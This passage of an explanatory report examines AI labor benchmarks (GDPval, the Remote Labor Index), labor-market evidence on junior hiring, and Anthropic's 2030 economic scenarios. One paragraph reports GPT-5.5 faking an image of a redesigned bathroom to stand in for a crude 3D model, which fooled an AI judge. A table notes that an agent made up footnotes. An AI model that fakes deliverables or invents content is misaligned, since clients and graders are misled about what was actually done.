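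In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47 percent, where 50 percent would mean that graders favored AI and experts equally often. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied on 84.9 percent of tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 on 80.3 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 67.3 percent.

OpenAI's more recent launch announcements don't include a success rate against experts. *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives scores from GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval in which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compares models' work with that of other models. *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, has no GDPval result.

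Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points, on a scale that sets another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600. The previous version set human experts at about 1,000, according to the *GDPval-AA v2* page on the wiki systems-analysis.ru. Without a human reference point, the v2.1 ranking can help a firm choose between models, but not between a model and a person.

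The other benchmark is the *Remote Labor Index*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. It contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours and earned them more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, timed to a recorded voiceover.

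Three evaluators compare each AI product with the professional's and judge whether it fails, meets or exceeds that standard. The majority judgment counts, and the *automation rate* is the share of projects judged to meet or exceed the standard. Scale Labs reports that the evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time. This high agreement is less reassuring because nearly all the early projects failed. If each evaluator had accepted 3 percent of projects at random, any two would still have agreed about 94 percent of the time.

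At launch, the best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5 percent). UNU's *Beyond the Hype* gives 2.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7 percent for GPT-5. Less than eight months later, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 percent for Fable 5, based on the 218 projects evaluators had graded by then. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so the 15.8 percent figure is probably out of date.

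### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT-5.5 matched or beat experts on 84.9 percent of GDPval's tasks but completed 6.3 percent of the Remote Labor Index's projects. Those projects take a professional about 25 hours on average, but their length probably doesn't explain the gap. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less likely to succeed on the projects that took people longer.

The kind of work matters more. GDPval consists largely of documents and spreadsheets, which language models handle well, while many freelance projects call for animation, audio or 3D design. A person can transcribe a piece of music fairly quickly, but models still could not do it reliably. Windfall Trust also points out that GDPval's tasks come with detailed specifications, while the freelance briefs are incomplete, as clients' briefs usually are.

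Neither benchmark requires knowledge of a particular firm. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) say the tasks in both are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over a whole profession. So even the low score on the Remote Labor Index is a generous estimate of what AI could do as an employee, at least for the kinds of work it covers.

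Human grading is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge and tuned it on earlier models. The judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human evaluators did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, while its 3D model was crude. A judge could detect this only by opening the 3D file, and agents are still weak at using 3D software.

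Freelancers earned an average of about $583 a project, or $23 an hour. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. Fable 5 failed 84.2% of projects, so a client who always tried it first and hired a freelancer after each failure would pay up to about $641 a project ($150 + 84.2% × $583), even if checking were free. With Opus 4.8, the client would pay at most about $585, almost the same as hiring a freelancer from the start. Clients would pay less if they could tell in advance which projects suited AI.

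### A researcher's own job

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a less rigorous test that was closer to ordinary work. In February 2026, an Epoch researcher spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get agents to do each of three tasks from Epoch's own work, and judged whether the result was good enough to use.

| Task | What happened | Even odds of first-try success |
|---|---|---|
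| Rebuild the web interface for an economic model with more than forty parameters | Claude Code made a working site with wrong results and missing features | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | After about forty comments on two drafts, Claude Opus 4.5's article still had so many errors that rewriting it was easier | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Claude's browser extension struggled to copy and paste; ChatGPT Atlas moved the text to one site but made up the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

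The researcher gave each task only a 5 or 10 percent chance of success by the end of 2026. Copying the article, about two hours of tedious work for a person, went worst. Success on all three tasks would not have eliminated the job. For example, even if Claude wrote better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, the staff would still have to ask good follow-up questions during the recording.

One person picked the tasks and judged the results, and a more practiced user might have got more out of the agents. But unlike both benchmarks, the trial held the work to the standard of someone who has to put their name to it.

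The models in the trial are now old. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 4.6, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, as well as Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. OpenAI has released GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 and the GPT-6 series. Agents have also become much better at using a computer, which the third task required. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes per task. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent and took about 40 minutes. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, the score rose from 18.1 to 41.4 percent. The February results are therefore more useful as a guide to running such a trial than as a measure of what AI can do in December.

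### What the data leave out

Test scores leave out the cost of setup, which the testers do themselves. The Center for AI Safety gave each agent a computer with more than thirty professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics chip when the work needed one. An insurer would have to pay for an equivalent setup and connect it to its claims records.

The tasks leave out firm context because their writers supply everything the worker needs. Some newer tests are more like office work. AA-Briefcase, another benchmark from Artificial Analysis, gives agents projects that would last weeks, with thousands of source files. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Briefcase but about 45 points lower on GDPval-AA, where it took roughly half as many steps per task. But both scales only compare models with one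 another.

Coordination is harder to test, because much of it is waiting for other people and responding to what they do. O\*NET lists consulting with lawyers as one of the claims handler's tasks, and a rater might well decide that AI could draft the questions. The rating would not reflect the week it takes to get an answer, or the fact that the handler then has to revise the settlement offer.

How often people do each task can change the result a great deal. In a simple count, each of the handler's 29 tasks makes up 3.4 percent of the job. But if the handler enters twenty payments a day at two minutes each and attends two day-long mediations a year, payments take about 8 percent of working time and mediations less than 1 percent. O\*NET's frequency bands help, but a researcher still has to guess the hours.

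### Ten, fifty or ninety percent of what

A threshold such as "half of all work" depends on what one counts. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, and 350,000 writing and editing jobs at about $70,000. As an illustration, imagine an economy made up of only these two occupations and 5 million kitchen workers who earn $32,000 each.

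| If AI could do only this work | Share of occupations | Share of workers | Share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 33% | 24% | 55% |
| Writing and editing | 33% | 5% | 6% |
| Kitchen work | 33% | 71% | 39% |

AI that could do only software engineering would meet a 50 percent threshold measured by pay but not one measured by number of workers, and the reverse is true of AI that could do only kitchen work. Counting occupations is the worst of the three measures because it gives the writers as much weight as a group of workers fourteen times as large. *Wage-bill weighting*, which counts each job or task by the total pay that goes to it, is the best guide to how much employers could save and how much the economy might change, but the number of workers is a better guide to how many people would need help.

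Even a share of pay doesn't show whether AI could do half of every job or all of half the jobs. Eloundou and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by giving both the share of workers affected and the share of each worker's tasks affected.

A 10 percent threshold would give early warning, but ordinary software could also meet it over a few decades. The economic Turing test sets the threshold at 50 percent of pay. Even a perfect score on GDPval couldn't show that AI had reached it, because the occupations GDPval covers earn only about a quarter of American wages. AI certainly couldn't meet a 90 percent threshold without robots, and by then it would be too late for a warning to be useful. A 90 percent threshold also requires more precision than the task lists allow. If O\*NET's tasks covered 90 percent of what people do at work, AI that could do 90 percent of the listed tasks might be able to do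 only 81 percent of the work.

### How success shrinks the share

Automated tasks drop off any up-to-date list of human work, so it matters that Karnofsky tied his list to 2016. If tasks are weighted by current pay, the automated share shrinks too, because automated work becomes cheap. Suppose that farm workers earn $50 of every $100 of pay, and machines then take over all farm work at a tenth of the cost. Machines now do 50 percent of the work by the old weights, but only 9 percent by the new ones ($5 out of $55). Once the former farm workers earn $50 in other jobs, the machines' share drops below 5 percent.

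This is the *base-year problem*, and people disagree about which weights to use. *ParrotRobot's Shortform* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, favors weights from after the economy has adjusted to AI. More than half of England's workers once farmed, but nobody would say that farm machinery can do most economically valuable work today. On this view, AI does most work only if it still does so under the new weights, in which case most income would go to AI and far less than half to labor.

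A commenter replied that someone in 1800 who asked how much of our economy depends on farm machinery would get a tiny number, similar to the one for top hats, and conclude that neither mattered. AI might likewise do all remote work for almost nothing while people still earned a living from manual work. ParrotRobot answered that if the weights were fixed in the past, fifty years of ordinary software could meet the threshold without anyone feeling that AGI had arrived.

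The commenter's fixed weights are better for a warning about jobs, since the people at risk hold the jobs that exist now. ParrotRobot's objection is about speed, and adding a deadline would answer it. For example, "AI can do work that earned half of all pay in 2025, by 2035" excludes gradual change over fifty years. Weights updated as the economy changes are better for judging whether AI has come to dominate it.

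### The version that public data can support

With public data, anyone can estimate a fixed-year share of tasks weighted by pay:

share = base-year pay for tasks that AI can do / all base-year pay

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the number of workers and their average pay by occupation, which together give each occupation's total pay. O\*NET's frequency ratings can be used to divide that pay roughly among tasks, and β or observed exposure can serve as a proxy for whether AI can do each task. Anthropic's calculation is similar but weights occupations by employment, so weighting by total pay would only require multiplying by average pay as well.

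Software engineers earn a total of about $226 billion a year, by Epoch's figures. If the averages for computer and mathematical occupations apply to them, about $213 billion of that pays for tasks that models could speed up, and $75 billion for tasks that people already do with Claude. Neither sum is the amount employers could save. Doubling the speed of the work would free about half of the $213 billion, before subtracting any spending on AI.

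Mertens and colleagues had workers rate whether AI's results were usable without edits. These ratings would be a better input than β because they measure quality, but they cover only text-based tasks, and the formula would still lack a price. Firms learn what AI costs in a job, including setup and checking, by trying it, and few publish the results.

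## Which labor-market signs would show a threshold had been crossed

Outsiders usually have to infer what AI costs a firm from the firm's hiring and dismissals. An insurer that stops replacing the claims handlers who leave has probably found AI cheaper than a new hire, while one that dismisses handlers has probably found it cheaper than its existing staff. Either inference can be wrong, because firms also cut staff when business is bad.

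The signs should appear in a rough order. Hiring should fall before layoffs rise, because firms have already paid to recruit and train their current staff. Junior hiring should fall first, since beginners need the most training and have the least unwritten knowledge. Vacancies of every kind should then fall relative to output, followed by a rise in layoffs. Pay in exposed occupations falls once enough people compete for fewer jobs. Labor's share of national income falls when firms' savings on wages become large relative to the economy. GDP growth near 10 percent a year would require AI to do a large part of all work. The later steps are less certain, because workers may keep their jobs by accepting pay cuts, so wages could fall before layoffs rise.

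The best evidence on junior hiring is a payroll study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports figures on job advertisements. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the signs that should come later.

| Sign | Data source | Delay | Other possible causes | Latest US reading |
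|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer junior hires | Payroll records | About six weeks | Interest rates, the end of the pandemic hiring boom, remote work, disrupted schooling | Employment at ages 22–25 in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with less exposed ones, June 2026 (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) |
| Fewer vacancies for a given output | Government survey of job openings, online advertisements, output statistics | One to three months | Fewer people quitting | Entry-level share of advertisements 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, year to June 2026, not adjusted for output (Irwin and Brown) |
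| Layoffs | Employers' announcements, government survey of separations | Days to about five weeks | Recession, employers who blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway | 121,401 announced cuts that employers attributed to AI, January to October 2026 (Challenger, Gray & Christmas) |
| Falling wages in exposed jobs | Payroll records, official pay by occupation | Six weeks for payrolls, about a year for official figures | Inflation, a changing mix of workers | Little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs, June 2026 (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) |
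| Falling labor share | National accounts | One to three months, then revisions | A decline that began decades before AI | About 60% of income (Korinek and colleagues) |
| GDP growth near 10% a year | National accounts | About a month, then revisions | Rebound from a recession, a construction boom | Nowhere near 10%; the trend is about 2% (Korinek and colleagues) |

Vacancies mean little unless they are compared with output. An insurer that advertises half as many jobs while handling the same number of claims may need fewer people, or it may be losing fewer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hiring and leaving rates have both fallen since 2022 in every age group, so many American firms have fewer departures to replace. They also cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to advertise jobs they have less intention of filling, which could hide a fall in real vacancies.

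### Young workers on American payrolls

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used anonymous records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. They followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in the sample each month. They sorted occupations into fifths by their exposure to AI, measured by β, a rating of how much language models could speed up an occupation's tasks.

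Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89/110 = 0.81). That figure measures the gap between the two groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Employment in the whole age group fell by only 2 percent, and employment at all ages rose by 6 percent. The gap has grown from 15 percent in July 2025.

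Firms hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. Young workers' rate of leaving their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. This is expected when AI's cost lies between the two break-even points. Older workers' employment showed no comparable gap between exposed and other occupations.

Anthropic's usage records distinguish tasks that people delegate to Claude from tasks they do with its help. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people delegated a lot of tasks to Claude, but not in those where they mostly used it for help. In the second group, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster than elsewhere.

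Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces written knowledge, which schools and manuals teach, and complements tacit knowledge. They measured how much an occupation relies on written knowledge by the education it requires and by subjects such as mathematics and law. For tacit knowledge, they used required work experience, on-the-job training and activities such as coaching and resolving conflicts. Junior employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on written knowledge, while mid-career and senior employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge.

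The evidence on tacit knowledge is stronger because the pattern remains after controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation. With the same control, the link between written knowledge and weak junior employment is no longer statistically significant, probably because written knowledge and college degrees overlap so much.

The pay figures don't fit the prediction that starting pay would fall before existing employees' pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear relationship between exposure and starting pay for young workers, but pay grew slightly more slowly for people who stayed in exposed jobs. Employers may be slow to change pay scales. The records also cover only base pay, so they would not show a cut in bonuses or shares, which matter most in some of the best-paid exposed jobs.

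### Evidence from other studies

French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for France's central bank, compares occupations by how easily generative AI could do or assist with their tasks. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Since the end of 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in the exposed occupations. Fewer contracts are ending too, and firms that use AI intensively have about the same total employment as other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

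Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November 2026 report by Head Topics. Youth hiring fell in Canada too, but the decline included jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a cause that affects young people generally.

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the group RAISE US took a simpler approach. They extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in American white-collar employment and compared it with actual employment. Irwin and Brown report that the trend reaches about 33.4 million jobs, while actual employment is about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million, or 4.5 percent. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The two groups say that firms never hired the missing workers, but warn that higher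 interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The method can't separate these causes from AI because it counts any slowdown after 2019 as missing jobs.

In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic used a government household survey and their own measure, observed exposure, and found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. They also found that people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14 percent less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, though this result was barely statistically significant.

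### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in the ADP data, and in 2022 about 57 percent of them worked in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. A 19 percent shortfall among those young workers in exposed occupations equals only about 1 percent of all employment (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19). A comparison of firms' total employment, like the one in France, could easily miss that. The unemployment rate could miss it too, since a graduate who can't find an office job may take another kind of job or go back to university.

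The size of the gap also depends on the sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the Census Bureau's annual household survey for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the survey, and the 2-point gap could be chance. In professional, information and financial services the two sources nearly agreed, at 23 and 21 points. Most of the difference came from education, health and public administration. ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm, so some young people may have found work at small firms that the payroll data miss.

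The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, but higher rates hit industries such as construction hardest, and those have little exposure to AI. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left the gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI unchanged at 18 points. That sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and may capture office work poorly. The timing is better evidence that interest rates don't explain the gap, because it kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

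**Post-pandemic hiring.** Young workers' employment in exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom by November 2022, but the other 17 need a different explanation. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations hardly changes the result, so a slump in technology hiring is not enough to explain it. The Burning Glass figures are harder to separate from the boom because they measure the fall in white-collar jobs from April 2023, soon after it, and compare entry-level advertisements with an average that includes it.

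Education is the most serious alternative explanation for the gap. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves it, from 18 points to 9. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points, which is no longer statistically significant. The smaller figure is the better estimate if the pandemic damaged graduates' education. The larger figure is better if AI replaces what colleges teach, because controlling for education then removes part of AI's own effect.

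Other economists, using online profiles and job advertisements, have found that remote work explains much of the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring, though it explains little of that link in the payroll data. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) notes that the easier a job is to do remotely, the easier it is to automate, so the effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate.

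Junior hiring in occupations exposed to AI has almost certainly weakened in the United States and France. AI probably caused some of this, but the studies don't show how much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early indicators rather than estimates of AI's effect.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

The Anthropic Institute published Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios for the American economy in September 2026. They are not forecasts, and the economists attach no probabilities to them. Each scenario starts with how much work AI could do and how much of that work people would use it for:

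share of work done with AI = share AI could do × share of that work for which people use it

Korinek and colleagues count work by the pay it earned before AI, which avoids the base-year problem. For mid-2026 they put the first share at 14 percent and the second at 10 percent, so AI takes part in 1.4 percent of work. The scenarios differ in how fast both shares grow and how often AI does the work alone instead of helping a person.

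| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Work AI could do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per ten automated | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| **Outcomes in 2030** | | | |
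| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labor share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

"Cognitive" work here means management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of workers. The extreme scenario assumes that people who lose these jobs find it much harder than usual to change occupations. Wages outside cognitive work rise by 34 percent in that scenario, because cheaper office work increases demand for workers such as builders and electricians, and few people can move into those jobs quickly.

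These figures suggest that unemployment is a poor test on its own. In the substantial scenario, it stays at an ordinary 4.6 percent while the labor share drops almost four points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. In the extreme scenario, unemployment depends on how quickly pay adjusts. If cognitive wages could fall freely, unemployment would be only 3.1 percent, but those wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI. Anthropic (2026) still recommends unemployment as the main trigger for government help, at levels near 5 and 10 percent, because it is familiar and regularly measured. It also advises governments to watch wages, labor force participation, underemployment and the labor share.

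Falling wages are not a reliable test either. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, concludes that fully automating production would sharply raise growth and lower the labor share, but could raise or lower wages. A rapid fall in the labor share alongside very fast growth would therefore be the clearest evidence of transformative AI, but it would come too late to serve as a warning. In the extreme scenario, unemployment has already reached 11.9 percent by the time AI could do half of all work.

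The 2026 readings can't show which scenario is closest, because almost all of the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027. Korinek and colleagues say that none can be ruled out yet.

### Are the growth figures plausible?

The model's growth figures come from two sources. One is productivity, which rises by roughly

labor share × share of work done with AI × gain on that work

with the gain in logarithms, so that work 2.2 times as productive counts as 0.80. In the extreme scenario this gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.80, or about 14 percent. The full model gives 13.4 percent. Most of the remaining rise in GDP comes from new capital, such as data centers.

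The second source, extra capital, is the weaker one. The extreme scenario needs a capital stock 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues put the normal stock at about three and a half years of output, so the extra capital would be worth almost two years of American GDP, and most of it would have to appear after 2027. They concede that they assume more capital than historical saving rates would imply, but argue that firms can build computing capacity in a year or two with money from around the world. If capital responded much less readily, GDP would be 21 percent higher than without AI instead of 32 percent higher, and average wages would be 9 percent lower instead of 10 percent higher.

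According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, economists who read a draft disagreed about its growth figures. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. More than one thought the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress. Even in the model's extreme scenario, AI adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030, because physical tasks still hold research back. Some reviewers also questioned whether occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

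Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT and one of the reviewers, has published a productivity estimate close to the modest scenario. The disagreement is mostly about how much work AI will do by 2030. In this model, AI can't produce rapid growth by doing only four percent of work, however well it does it.

### If adoption takes decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the search for a threshold. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that no level of capability will bring sudden economic effects, because companies must first build products, reorganize work around them and satisfy regulators. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) gives the example of electricity, which did little to raise measured productivity for almost forty years after the first power stations opened, partly because factories had to change their layouts to benefit from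 it. On this view, if a system passed the economic Turing test tomorrow, we could infer little from that about employment five years later.

Surveys of firms give this argument some support, as they suggest that buying AI is much easier than changing how a firm works. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67 percent of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI at the start of 2026, but only 31 percent of those users had seen productivity gains. For 38 percent of firms, the main obstacle to using more AI was a lack of uses for it. According to the official survey that Korinek and colleagues cite, 18 percent of U.S. firms used AI in late 2025.

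The main reply is that job losses from automation may come late but fast. Suppose a translation agency has thirty staff whose work consists of ten equally long tasks, and AI takes over one task a year. For nine years, translation gets cheaper and just enough new customers arrive to keep all thirty people busy. In the tenth year, AI takes over the last task and all thirty jobs disappear, even though adoption was as gradual as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

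They could answer that the last tasks remain with people because a law may require a person's signature or customers may not trust a machine, and that these obstacles would disappear at different times in different firms. Whole occupations would then shrink gradually even if each firm changed suddenly. This is plausible for claims handlers, whom some states license, but much less so for translators of product manuals. If AI caused the fall in junior hiring, that fall also suggests that some effects can arrive within four years of a new technology.

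The translators would get no warning from employment figures alone, but they would from output per worker. After five years each of them would handle twice as much text as before, and after nine years ten times as much. An agency that increased its output tenfold without hiring anyone would show the second sign in the table, fewer vacancies for a given output, long before its first layoff.
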